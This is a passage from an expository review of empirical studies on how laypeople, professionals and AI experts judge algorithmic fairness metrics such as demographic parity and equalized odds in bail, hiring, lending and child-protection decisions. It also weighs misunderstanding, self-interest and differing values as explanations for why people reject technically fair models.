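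A match with demographic parity means only that it fitted a person's answers better than three alternatives did. Those alternatives did not include equal false positive rates, the basis of ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. The team did test that metric in a version without demographic parity, and most participants then could not be confidently matched to any metric. This suggests that few people were following false positive rates, but the team never compared the two metrics directly.

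Showing only ten people on each screen may also have favoured demographic parity. Dividing ten people by race and gender leaves two or three in each group on average, and a group without any reoffenders has no false negative rate. Participants could always easily count the people an algorithm had flagged. The researchers tried to remove this advantage in a second version, which had a menu showing every disparity already calculated. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 participants in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the skin cancer scenario. With so few participants, the drop could be due to chance, or it could mean that some of the earlier support in the medical scenario came from people who had relied on the easiest count.

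About four in five participants were under 40, and 74% called themselves liberal, compared with 33% of the US population. In the crime scenario, though, demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives, and the figures for younger and older participants were just as close. The sample's skew toward young and liberal people may therefore matter less than it first appears, but only 19% of participants were conservative, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

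Because every pair of algorithms had equal accuracy, the main experiment could not show how much accuracy people would give up for equality. The team asked about that in a separate survey with three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| A2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| A3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants gave more weight to accuracy when the stakes were higher. They weighted it more heavily for skin cancer than for flu severity, and for jail time than for bail decisions. But rejecting A3, the equality option, doesn't show indifference to equality, because A3 is less accurate than A1 for both women and men, and someone who cared only about women would choose A2. The survey also concerned equal accuracy, which matched no one in the main crime scenario and 3% of participants in the skin cancer scenario.

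### Choices between models with visible error rates

Demographic parity did worse in an experiment that showed participants rates rather than individual cases. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) told 502 Mechanical Turk workers that a city was considering a model to decide whether defendants charged with non-violent crimes should get bail. Each participant compared two models. One treated black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another, and the other model did the reverse.

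The researchers used four properties: accuracy, the false positive rate (here, how often a model wrongly denied bail), the share of defendants granted bail (which demographic parity requires to be equal across groups), and whether the model used race as an input. The four properties make six pairs, and each pair had one version that disadvantaged black defendants and one that disadvantaged white defendants. This gave 12 conditions with about 42 people in each.

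Participants' clearest preference was for equal false positive rates over equal accuracy. One model wrongly denied bail at a rate of 35% in both groups, but its accuracy was 79% in one group and 53% in the other. The other model was 61% accurate in both groups but wrongly denied bail at rates of 45% and 24%. When white defendants were at a disadvantage, 53.7% of participants probably or definitely preferred equal false positive rates and 14.6% preferred equal accuracy. When black defendants were at a disadvantage, the figures were 56.8% and 18.2%, and in both cases the remaining participants were unsure.

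Participants who just wanted fewer mistakes would also have chosen the model with equal false positive rates. If the groups are the same size, it is right 66% of the time overall, compared with 61% for the other model. But a preference for fewer mistakes can hardly explain the whole result, because the other pairs involving accuracy used the same figures and produced no significant preference. The researchers took some of the rates from ProPublica's COMPAS data but had to invent others, including the gap between 79% and 53%.

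Participants also preferred equal false positive rates to demographic parity, by 47.4% to 15.8%, but only when white defendants were at a disadvantage. Harrison and colleagues found no significant preference when black defendants were at a disadvantage. In nine of the 12 conditions, participants had no significant preference between the two models, and at least 24.4% favoured each one.

Equal error rates also did well in a much smaller study about child protection. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with four parents and eight social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. They discussed a model like the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff at a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania decide which reports to investigate. Participants explored synthetic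 cases for about 90 minutes while thinking aloud.

Participants said which of three conditions a fair model should satisfy for each of five attributes, such as the family's race and the child's age. The conditions were equalized odds, demographic parity and unawareness (the model ignores the attribute), and participants could endorse several or none. They supported equalized odds in 40 of 60 judgements (66.7%), demographic parity in 26 (43.3%) and unawareness in 25 (41.7%). The 60 judgements came from only 12 people, who each considered all five attributes.

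The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. Several participants objected to demographic parity because they expected base rates to differ. One thought very young children were at higher risk, and another expected more girls than boys among the high-risk cases of alleged sexual abuse. A social-work student worried that designing a model to achieve equal rates would shift the focus to meeting a number. Participants who supported equalized odds mostly wanted the model to be as accurate as possible for everyone. When the interviewers pointed out that equalizing error rates might require making the model worse for one group, many participants refused to accept this. One of them still endorsed equalized odds for every attribute, while another opposed it for this reason. One parent was willing to accept the loss of accuracy.

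The wording may have increased support for equalized odds. Participants heard it described as being equally accurate at identifying low-risk and high-risk cases, which sounds appealing when the trade-off isn't mentioned. Their later refusals to accept that trade-off suggest that much of the 66.7% support was for accuracy.

Evidence from hiring supports this. In *Human perceptions of fairness*, Sengewald, Schlichter and colleagues (2023) ran a survey experiment with 258 people about algorithms that choose whom to invite to a job interview. Participants rated demographic parity as less fair than a more complex rule that takes into account whether the people invited were eligible. Sasaki and colleagues identify that rule as equalized odds. This is nearly the opposite of what Srivastava and colleagues found, and the sample was larger. But a difference between average ratings does not show how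 many people would have chosen each rule.

### Rules outside the list of group metrics

All these studies asked about groups, but people may care more about how a decision compares one applicant with another. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a scenario in which a loan officer has $50,000 to divide between two applicants. Participants, also Mechanical Turk workers, rated the fairness of three decisions: giving all the money to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, splitting it equally, and dividing it in proportion to the repayment rates.

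In the first study, each of 200 participants saw one of four pairs of repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional rule gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200. Participants rated this rule fairer than an equal split for every pair. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the stronger applicant when the rates were 55% and 50%, or 70% and 40%, but not significantly fairer when they were 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%. They rated an equal split fairer than giving everything to the stronger applicant when the rates were nearly the same, at 55% and 50%.

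A second study, with 1,800 new participants, added the applicants' race. Participants again usually rated the proportional division fairest, though its lead over an equal split was not significant when the repayment rates were 55% and 50%. Race affected how they ranked the other two decisions. With rates of 70% and 40%, they rated an equal split as fairer than giving everything to the stronger applicant only if the stronger applicant was white. With a wider gap in rates, they rated giving everything to the stronger applicant as fairer than an equal split only if that applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues read this as support for affirmative action. The finding is also a problem for all the group metrics, because they give the same result when the groups swap places.

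The researchers call the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", which is easy to confuse with calibration within groups, a different concept that concerns whether a score means the same thing for everyone. A bank that must either approve or reject each loan in full could not easily follow the proportional rule. Some participants may also have chosen the proportional division as a compromise, because it lies between the other two options.

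Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, gave participants much more freedom. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, 30 people assessed a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. They chose which features mattered for fairness, picked a metric for each one, and set the largest gap they would accept. They could choose from demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and several other metrics, presented with plain explanations and worked results, or invent their own.

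Participants chose counterfactual fairness most often, 31 times. It requires that an applicant's result stay the same if a feature such as gender changes and everything else about the applicant stays the same. Participants chose their own definitions 28 times, equal opportunity 20 times and equalized odds 10 times. One person could make several choices, so these are not counts of people. Participants often wanted different metrics for different features, and they cared about many features that the law does not protect.

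The counts come from 26 people, most under 30 and nearly all with university degrees. Luo and colleagues excluded the other four because those participants judged fairness by which features the model should consider, not by its results. The researchers also removed part of the data from three participants who wanted the model to ignore certain features. These exclusions were reasonable in a study of outcomes, but the counts leave out people for whom no outcome metric was the right test.

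A more recent study, *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), found that 85 participants judging a medical model did not equate fairness with demographic parity, and that their beliefs about why groups differed affected their judgements. Neither this study nor the one discussed above was designed to replicate an earlier experiment.

### The same questionnaire in four countries

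Most of these participants lived in the United States. The best evidence on whether people elsewhere would choose differently comes from the survey by Sasaki and colleagues, in which respondents in four countries chose a metric for hiring, a school art prize and an employee award.

The leading choice was quantitative parity in France, equal opportunity in Japan and the United States, and equalized odds in China overall. The Chinese results varied with the scenario. Country made more difference than gender or religion, and people who shared a religion chose differently in different countries. American answers were closer to Japanese than to French ones, although the researchers had expected France to resemble the United States and China to resemble Japan.

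They suggest that French respondents favoured equal numbers because France commonly practises affirmative action aimed at balanced representation. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask respondents for their reasons. The French result also depends on only 241 people, because the analysis excluded the three quarters of French respondents who failed the comprehension check. In China, 512 people passed, so the French sample is much more selective and the two samples differ in more than nationality.

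The American result is weak evidence that Americans prefer equal opportunity to equalized odds. The researchers think that respondents may not have distinguished the two metrics clearly. The questionnaire gave them very similar names, "equal probability for qualified candidates" and "equal probability for qualified/unqualified candidates".

Most respondents chose different metrics in different scenarios. The share who chose the same metric in all three was 37% in China, 35% in France, 40% in Japan and 30% in the United States. If everyone had picked at random among the four metrics, only about 6% would have been this consistent, so the answers were not purely random. But a respondent who always ticked the first option would also count as consistent.

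Respondents were about as likely to choose the same metric for two similar scenarios as for two less similar ones. The hiring and employee award scenarios both compared men with women and measured merit by sales, and 44% to 55% of respondents in each country chose the same metric for both. The art prize scenario compared the children of artists with other children, yet 46% to 54% chose the same metric for it as for hiring. If people were carefully adjusting the metric to the context, one might expect them to repeat their choice more often when the scenarios were similar. Some of the switching may therefore reflect weakly held preferences. Researchers would have to ask people about the same scenario twice to find out how much.

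### Why the results conflict

| Study | Participants | Decision | Rules on offer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 100 online workers per scenario | Predicting reoffending or skin cancer | Demographic parity; equal accuracy; equal false negative rates; predictive parity | Demographic parity matched 80% (crime) and 73% (cancer) |
| Saxena and colleagues | 200, then 1,800 online workers | Dividing a loan between two applicants | All to the stronger applicant; equal split; proportional split | Proportional split usually rated fairest |
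| Harrison and colleagues | 502 online workers | Granting bail | Pairs drawn from equal accuracy, equal false positive rates, demographic parity and not using race | Equal false positive rates beat equal accuracy; no significant preference in 9 of 12 conditions |
| Cheng and colleagues | 8 social-work students, 4 parents | Screening reports of child abuse | Equalized odds; demographic parity; unawareness | Equalized odds endorsed in 66.7% of judgements |
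| Sengewald and colleagues | 258 people | Inviting job applicants to interview | Demographic parity; equal opportunity; equalized odds | Demographic parity rated less fair than a rule based on eligibility |
| Sasaki and colleagues | 1,000 people in each of four countries | Hiring, art prize, employee award | Quantitative parity; demographic parity; equal opportunity; equalized odds; another rule | Equalized odds (China), quantitative parity (France), equal opportunity (Japan, US) |
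| Luo and colleagues | 26 people | Rating credit | A menu of metrics, or a new one | Counterfactual fairness chosen 31 times, participants' own definitions 28 times |

The sharpest conflict in the table is between Srivastava and colleagues and Harrison and colleagues. Both asked Mechanical Turk workers about criminal justice in the United States at about the same time, but demographic parity won easily in the first experiment and never won significantly in the second. Because the country and domain were the same, the difference must come mostly from how the researchers designed the task.

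For one thing, the studies asked different questions. The word "discriminatory" draws attention to differences between groups, whereas a person asked about fairness may also object to a model that treats everyone badly. In the bail experiment, 39% of participants rated at least one model as unbiased or only somewhat biased, but also as not fair or only somewhat fair. One participant explained that the model was not biased because it wrongly denied bail equally to both groups, but that 35% was still a high rate of mistakes.

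But wording cannot be the whole explanation. Participants in the bail experiment rated bias as well as fairness, and they leaned significantly towards "biased" for only one of the 24 models, which satisfied demographic parity but wrongly denied bail to black defendants more often than to white ones. If the word "discriminatory" were enough to make people favour demographic parity, the word "biased" should have had a similar effect.

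The display probably mattered more. Participants in both experiments could find out about mistakes, but Srivastava and colleagues mostly left them to work out error rates from ten coloured figures. Harrison and colleagues printed the rates on bar charts and described a false positive as a defendant "mistakenly denied bail", which makes the injustice hard to overlook. They suggest this difference in display as one possible reason for the conflicting results. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) gives some support to this view. It reports an online study of 80 people in which the way a model's results were visualised significantly changed how fair people thought the model was.

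Participants' choices also depend on the options researchers offer. Quantitative parity was the most popular choice in France, but none of the other studies included it. Participants chose between demographic parity and equal false positive rates in the bail experiment, but never in the adaptive one. People who could write their own metric often did, and some participants in the other studies would probably have done the same.

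Some people may prefer to use no model at all, but a survey that offers only two metrics would record them as supporters of one or the other. In eight of the 12 bail conditions, participants significantly preferred a human judge to either model. The one model that they significantly leaned towards calling fair granted bail to more black than white defendants without using race. Of the participants who saw it, 80.6% rated it mostly or completely fair, but only 44.4% would have chosen a model over a judge.

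The type of decision probably matters too, because people bring different knowledge to different decisions. Participants in the child protection study rejected demographic parity because they had reasons to expect different rates of abuse among infants and teenagers. An online worker judging ten invented defendants has no such knowledge, and may suspect that any difference between black and white defendants comes from prejudice. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, likewise found that attitudes depend heavily on where people expect it to be used. However, no study in the table gave the same people the same metrics in several very different domains, so the effect of the domain is hard to separate from the other differences between studies.

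There is even less evidence about national differences. Of the works that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3% covered the United States and only 10.4% compared countries. Evidence on how preferences between fairness metrics differ by country comes mainly from one survey, whose national samples passed the comprehension check at very different rates. The survey is good evidence that an American result may not hold in France, but it doesn't reliably show which metric French people prefer.

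A few findings are more reliable than any ranking of metrics. Many people object when they can see that a model makes more harmful mistakes about one group than another. Many also resist accepting worse predictions in exchange for equality, especially when mistakes are serious. Neither attitude implies a particular metric, and no single metric in these studies can be called the public's definition of fairness. Even when one metric wins a survey, a large minority disagrees. Harrison and colleagues therefore warn developers against settling the choice by a public vote, since a bare majority would leave many people unhappy with the result.

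## Misunderstanding, self-interest or different values

Suppose the bank explains to a refused applicant from group B that its model satisfies equalized odds, and the applicant still calls the model unfair. The applicant may have misunderstood the metric, resent the refusal, or understand the metric but think fairness requires something else.

If people see a technically fair model as unfair because they misunderstand the fairness metric, those who understand it better should object less, and a clear explanation should settle most disputes. If self-interest is the cause, people's judgments should depend on what the model decided about them, and those with nothing at stake should usually accept the metric. If people hold different values, some should keep objecting even when they understand the metric and have nothing to gain or lose.

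It also matters whose judgements researchers compare. Four groups are easy to run together:

- Specialists in metrics devise fairness metrics or apply them to models.
- Domain professionals, such as recruiters and social workers, know the work that a model would assist.
- Members of the general public usually have no special knowledge of either, and in most studies they judge an invented model.
- People subject to the decision have something to win or lose.

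One person can belong to several of these groups. Researchers have studied specialists in metrics the least. Surveys of AI experts mostly cover people who build or study AI systems, many of whom have probably never had to choose a fairness metric.

### Whether people understand the metrics

Many people misunderstand fairness metrics. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, 2020) described a metric as a rule that a decision-maker such as a hiring manager must follow, then asked nine questions about what it implies. One was whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. Under demographic parity, the correct answer is no, because one group may contain a larger share of the most qualified applicants than the other.

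Their first study tested only demographic parity, on 147 people recruited to roughly match the US population in ethnicity and education. Participants answered an average of 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. This score is less impressive than it looks, because seven of the questions had only two possible answers and someone who guessed would have got about half of those right.

In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned each of 349 participants to one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. The average score was 53%. Equal false negative rates was the hardest rule, with scores 11 percentage points below those for demographic parity. It is mathematically the same as equal opportunity, since a bank that refuses 20% of the applicants who would repay in each group approves the other 80%. But the wording may have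 been harder than the idea, because it draws attention to the qualified candidates whom the manager turns away. Several participants wrote that they did not understand why anyone would reject a qualified candidate.

In this study, scores for equalized odds were 8 points lower than those for demographic parity, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Sasaki and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that non-experts struggle with equalized odds. Education had a clearer effect, with participants who had at least a bachelor's degree scoring 14 points higher than those who had not finished high school.

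The test's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) fell from 0.71 in the first study to 0.38 in the second, so the researchers dropped the questions that did not fit with the rest. They kept seven questions for demographic parity but four for equal false negative rates, so the scores for the two metrics come from different sets of questions. The ranking of the metrics is therefore less certain than the general finding that people often misunderstand them.

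Participants who understood the rules better liked them slightly less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if misunderstanding caused their objections. In the first study, participants who disagreed with demographic parity had answered 7.0 questions correctly on average, and those who agreed with it had answered 5.5. In the second, comprehension had a rank correlation of −0.11 with both liking the rule and agreeing with it, which corresponds to only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. The real link may be stronger, because an unreliable comprehension test would make the correlation look weaker than it is, but nothing in the data suggests that the link is positive.

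Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a metric may also see the compromise it involves. Demographic parity can require a manager to pass over a stronger candidate, and someone who realises this has a reason to dislike it that a confused participant lacks. People who dislike a rule may also read it more carefully, and so understand it better.

Some people who seem to misunderstand a fairness rule may instead disagree with it. In the first study, 57 of 146 participants admitted that they had answered at least partly from their own ideas of the right decision, and they scored more than two points lower than those who applied the rule as given. Saha and colleagues think that most of the apparent misunderstanding is real, because the participants who did not follow the rule were worse at explaining it and less likely to say they disliked it. Researchers cannot rely on people's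 own reports of whether they have understood. In the second study, participants' confidence that they knew how to apply the rule was unrelated to their scores.

Comprehension was also poor in the survey by Sasaki and colleagues, who set a low bar of four correct answers out of eight. The numbers who reached it, out of 1,000 in each country, were:

| Country | Passed the comprehension check |
|---|---|
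| China | 512 |
| France | 241 |
| Japan | 496 |
| United States | 284 |

Even these figures may overstate how many people understood. If every question offered four answers, as the first two did, about 11% of people who ticked boxes at random would have passed. In France, that could account for up to about 100 of the 241. The figures could also be too low, because the questionnaire took around half an hour and some of those who failed may have been bored rather than confused. The faulty description of demographic parity in the English version may also have lowered American respondents' scores.

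Because the researchers excluded everyone who failed the comprehension check, their results cannot show whether comprehension changed people's preferences. But they also compared respondents by work experience and found no clear trend in which metrics people chose. Of the 4,000 respondents, 189 had worked in or studied machine learning for at least two years. If ordinary people preferred the wrong metrics because they lacked technical knowledge, this group should have chosen differently. This test is weak because the group was small, with only 17 people in Japan, and some of them were presumably excluded for failing the comprehension check.

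Teaching people about fairness tests more directly whether understanding closes the gap. *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann et al., 2022) describes a study of computer science undergraduates who took one discussion-based class on algorithmic fairness. Afterwards, the students were more inclined to prefer algorithms to human judges in criminal justice, but they agreed with one another no more than before, and on some topics their opinions varied more.

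Other studies in the same review had mixed results on how technical knowledge relates to perceived fairness. Araujo and colleagues found that people with more technical knowledge thought AI decisions were fairer, but Lee and Baykal found that people who knew more about programming thought an algorithm's division of household chores was less fair. Kasinidou and colleagues found that students' knowledge of AI made no difference.

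Clearing up a misunderstanding doesn't always end a dispute about whether a model is fair. ProPublica's journalists confused two percentages in their reply to Northpointe, but correcting that mistake doesn't resolve their complaint about unequal error rates.

### How a personal refusal changes the verdict

To measure self-interest, researchers have to give people a result that matters to them. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu told workers on Mechanical Turk that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Master" qualification, which gives workers access to tasks that often pay better. The researchers analysed responses from 579 people.

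Each worker first read about the algorithm and saw a table of its error rates by gender, age and race. In one version, the rates were between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group, so the algorithm nearly satisfied equal accuracy. In the other, the algorithm misclassified 10.7% of women and 2.6% of men, with similarly large gaps by age and race. Workers had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly before continuing. They then submitted their worker ID and learned whether they had passed, but the researchers had assigned passes and fails at random, which they disclosed at the end.

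Failing lowered workers' fairness ratings by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Unequal error rates lowered them by 0.40 points (0.18 to 0.62). For a worker who had expected to pass, the researchers' statistical model gives these average ratings:

| | Worker passed | Worker failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal error rates | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Very unequal error rates | 4.5 | 3.5 |

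Workers who failed under the technically fair algorithm rated it lower than other workers rated the biased algorithm that had passed them. Whether a worker passed or failed also explained more of the variation in ratings than bias did, though most of the variation remained unexplained. Adding the result to a statistical model that already included bias and workers' expectations raised the share explained by 12 percentage points, while adding bias to one that already included the result and expectations raised it by 2.

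The researchers assigned the results at random, so the gap in ratings cannot be due to contented people receiving better results, which could have explained the ratings of the German students in the study by Esch and colleagues. But a lower rating after a failure need not be selfish. A worker who is confident of deserving the qualification and fails has reason to think the algorithm makes mistakes, and one of the six statements in the fairness scale was about mistakes. About three quarters of the workers had expected to pass. Surprise cannot fully explain the lower ratings, however, because workers who had expected to fail also gave significantly lower ratings when they did.

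A complaint can be both self-interested and correct. The bank's model satisfies equalized odds but still refuses loans to some people who would have repaid them. These people have a personal reason to object, and they are right that the bank made a mistake.

People might also judge an algorithm by how it treats their own group, even when they themselves pass. The experiment found little evidence of this. The biased algorithm made about four times as many errors about women as about men, but women did not lower their ratings of it significantly more than men did. However, the error table did not show which kind of error it counted, so women could not tell whether the extra errors would help or harm them.

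Sasaki and colleagues suspect that group interest affects which metrics people choose. In their survey, men leaned slightly towards demographic parity and women towards equalized odds. To explain this difference, the researchers speculate that where most applicants are men, demographic parity benefits men by giving them most of the places.

Workers with less education reacted more strongly to their own result. The effect of failing was 1.14 points larger among people without a bachelor's degree than among those with a postgraduate degree, whose ratings barely changed. Wang, Harper and Zhu infer that education may help people look beyond their own interests. But only 70 workers had a postgraduate degree, and this was one of 22 interactions the researchers tested. An equally plausible explanation is that better-educated workers needed the qualification less.

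Technical knowledge had a small, separate effect. Workers with low computer literacy rated the algorithm 0.29 points less fair than those with high literacy did. This partly supports the idea that people who are unfamiliar with algorithms in general are more suspicious of them, although Saha and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with a particular rule tended to like it less.

The researchers also varied what they told workers about how the organisation had developed the algorithm and would use it. These details explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, but some changed how workers reacted to bias. Unequal error rates lowered ratings by about one point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the organisation's own staff had. Bias also lowered ratings more when the organisation published many details about the algorithm. The effect could easily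 differ for a loan or a prison sentence, since it depends so much on circumstances and Wang and colleagues tested only one decision and one pair of error tables.

That result applies to people subject to a decision. It cannot explain why online workers who judged invented defendants disagreed about bail models, since they had nothing to gain or lose.

### What AI experts and the public care about

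Asking people who work on AI and the public the same questions can show whether they want different things. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed a sample of 743 people that matched the US population on several characteristics, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Removing inattentive respondents left 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

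Respondents chose the five values they considered most important for AI systems from a list of 12. In the representative sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. These results count against the view that the public objects to models because their developers care too little about fairness.

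It fits better with studies of particular metrics, in which many participants resisted inaccurate predictions. A developer who makes a model less accurate to equalise its error rates may be giving up something that the public values more. When Jakesch and colleagues asked directly whether developers should put fairness or performance first, the representative sample split almost evenly. Across all respondents, people tended to favour fairness in a bank's loan decisions and performance in medical diagnosis.

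In the survey, familiarity with machine learning did not predict whether people put fairness above performance, so technical knowledge does not explain their disagreement. People who had experienced discrimination were also no more likely to put fairness first, though they might have been if they were thinking mainly of their own interests. Political views mattered more. Liberal-leaning respondents were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness first, and 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample. The researchers calculate that this imbalance explains about 27% of the difference in how practitioners evaluated fairness.

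The contrast between practitioners and the public is smaller than it first appears. When respondents rated values in a specific setting, such as a bank that screens loan applications, practitioners rated fairness and most other values as slightly less important than the public did. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, and people who volunteer for a survey about responsible AI may be unusually interested in fairness. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of practitioners, adds that such surveys reveal little about why people rank one value above another.

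In a larger pair of surveys from 2024, 55% of US adults and 55% of AI experts were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which come from 5,410 adults and 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences.

Experts and the public differed sharply in what they expected from AI. Among the experts, 56% thought it would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Someone who expects to lose from AI may well be harder to reassure with a fairness metric than someone who expects to gain, even if both are equally worried about bias. But the experts were also divided by gender, with 63% of men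 and 36% of women expecting a positive effect on the country.

Ullstein and colleagues compared 122 graduate and doctoral students who specialised in AI with 122 American online workers who knew little about it. All participants considered the same concrete case, whereas a general question about bias leaves respondents to imagine their own example. They read about a system that draws conclusions about people from a portrait photograph, such as whether they wear glasses or are trustworthy, and uses them either to choose an advertisement or to select job applicants. Participants rated whether the system should draw each of eight such conclusions, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

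The two groups gave nearly identical average ratings: 3.90 for the AI students and 3.88 for the online workers in the advertising case, and 4.54 for both in the hiring case. Purpose clearly affected the ratings, but the researchers detected no effect of AI knowledge. With samples of this size, they could have missed a small difference on any single item, but not a large gap between experts and laypeople.

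The reasons people gave did differ. AI students more often raised ethical concerns and the risk of discrimination, while online workers more often objected that a photograph was not enough evidence. This objection made up 56.7% of the workers' reasons about character traits in the hiring case, compared with 37.5% of the AI students' reasons. Knowledge of AI may not be the cause, because the figure was 39.3% in a further sample of 102 European undergraduates without much AI knowledge. The AI students also studied in Europe and were mostly young, so nationality or age could explain the contrast with the American workers.

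*What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), an earlier study of non-experts by some of the same researchers, suggests that lay objections don't come only from confusion. Some participants accepted a weakly supported conclusion because it was relevant to the decision, and some accepted an irrelevant one because the evidence was good. People who weigh evidence and relevance differently can disagree about a system even when they know how it works.

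### Professionals who understood the metrics and rejected them

Recruiters and diversity officers are a hard test for the misunderstanding explanation, because they know hiring well and think about fairness in their work. In *It's the most fair thing to do*, Sarkar and Liem (2024) interviewed 17 of them in the Netherlands for an average of 75 minutes each. The interviewers explained five fairness criteria as ways of choosing candidates for the next round of a selection, using pictures instead of formulas. They did not mention algorithms, so that distrust of computers would not affect the answers.

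Calibration confused most participants, who could not see where the scores came from. They said they understood the other four criteria well, and their comments mostly support this.

Participants objected to demographic parity for opposite reasons. In the interviewers' example, 30 women and 70 men apply and the employer selects 30% of each group, or 9 women and 21 men. Some participants disliked the rule because it considered gender, when they thought the employer should simply look for the best people. Others thought it did too little for women because a company dominated by men would stay that way, and they wanted a higher selection rate for women. Both groups understood the rule, so a better explanation would not resolve their disagreement.

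The professionals raised a different objection to equal opportunity. The rule requires an employer to know who is qualified, and in the interviewers' example this depended on whom a previous selection committee had chosen. Many participants said that the committee might have been biased, in which case the rule would copy its bias. Specialists also recognise this weakness. Hellman, for example, makes much the same point about using arrest records to measure crime.

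Sarkar and Liem avoided describing the committee's choices as the true outcome because they thought this would be misleading in hiring. Their wording made the rule's weakness easy to see. Participants might have accepted the same rule more readily if they had read about "qualified candidates", as in the survey by Sasaki and colleagues. If so, the clearer description of what an employer knows led to more disagreement.

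Most participants rated individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly, as fair, but many also thought it useless in practice. A recruiter with 23 years of experience said, "It's the most fair thing to do, but it doesn't make any sense". One difficulty was deciding who counts as similar. An academic in the study imagined a man and a woman who had each published 16 papers since their doctorates, although the woman had taken maternity leave twice. She had produced as many papers as he had in less working time.

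Participants had similar doubts about counterfactual fairness. Most agreed that changing only an applicant's gender should not change the decision, but many doubted that this rule would improve the balance of men and women in a company. They were judging the criteria on both fairness to each applicant and workforce diversity, and a criterion could treat each applicant fairly without making the workforce more diverse.

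Interviews with seventeen people cannot show how common these views are among recruiters. Sarkar and Liem also relied partly on participants' own ratings of their understanding, which can be a poor guide to how well they would score on a test. But a participant who points out that a rule will reproduce an earlier committee's bias has plainly understood that rule. The interviews do show that someone can understand a metric, have no personal stake in the decision and still reject the metric.

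### How much each explanation accounts for

None of these studies measured comprehension, personal stakes and values in the same people, or asked specialists in metrics and members of the public to judge the same technically fair model. Any estimate of how much each explanation contributes therefore relies on judgement.

Misunderstanding is very common, but it probably explains less of the objection to fair models than self-interest or different values do. The people who understood demographic parity best were the most critical of it, which we would not expect if misunderstanding were the main reason for objections. Misunderstanding does make survey answers less informative, and it may lead some people to choose the simplest rule on offer.

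Self-interest has the largest measured effect, but only on people who have just received a decision. It is probably a major reason why refused applicants rate a technically fair model as unfair, so companies have reason to be wary of treating customer ratings as a test of fairness. It explains little about the views of recruiters discussing invented candidates, or of members of the public who have nothing at stake when they answer a survey.

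Different values best explain the disagreement that remains among people who understand the metric and have no personal stake in the outcome. But those values do not depend simply on whether someone is a specialist. Liberals and conservatives differ over fairness and performance, recruiters differ over whether to favour women, and specialists in metrics differ over whether fairness requires equal error rates. When an ordinary person rejects a metric, some specialists will often agree.

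## Merit, causes and the factors a model may use

Group fairness metrics compare rates between groups. People who understand such a metric and have nothing at stake may still reject it because they care about things it leaves out, such as how long an applicant worked to build a good credit record, how badly the applicant needs the money, why one group repays more often than another, and whether the bank should have used the facts it did.

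### Equity, equality and need

In 1975 the social psychologist Morton Deutsch described three rules that people use to judge whether a distribution is just. The rules are equity, where people receive shares in proportion to what they contribute; equality, where everyone receives the same; and need, where those who lack most receive most. A family that runs a shop may pay its members by the hours they work, cut a birthday cake into equal slices, and spend most of its medical budget on a sick child, without anyone finding this unfair. Deutsch argued that the choice of rule depends on people's shared goal. Equity tends to dominate when the main goal is productivity, equality when it is good relations, and need when it is people's welfare and development.

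The group metrics reflect these rules only partly. Demographic parity applies equality to groups instead of individuals. Equal opportunity and equalized odds partly reflect equity, since they compare people who would repay with others who would, but an applicant who would barely manage the payments counts the same as one who would repay early. None of the metrics reflects need, unless the predicted outcome is itself a need, such as an illness. Participants in the loan study by Saxena and colleagues could rate an equal division of the money and a proportional one, which resembles equity, but not a division by need.

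*Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would give up equity to satisfy a group metric. The researchers asked 480 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 6, the fairness of several rankings of eight students for merit scholarships in a fictional school district. The top student received $8,000, the next $7,000, and so on down to $1,000. Participants saw each student's name, grade and group (black and white, or purple and yellow). They were told that a committee had produced the rankings, so distrust of algorithms should not have affected their answers.

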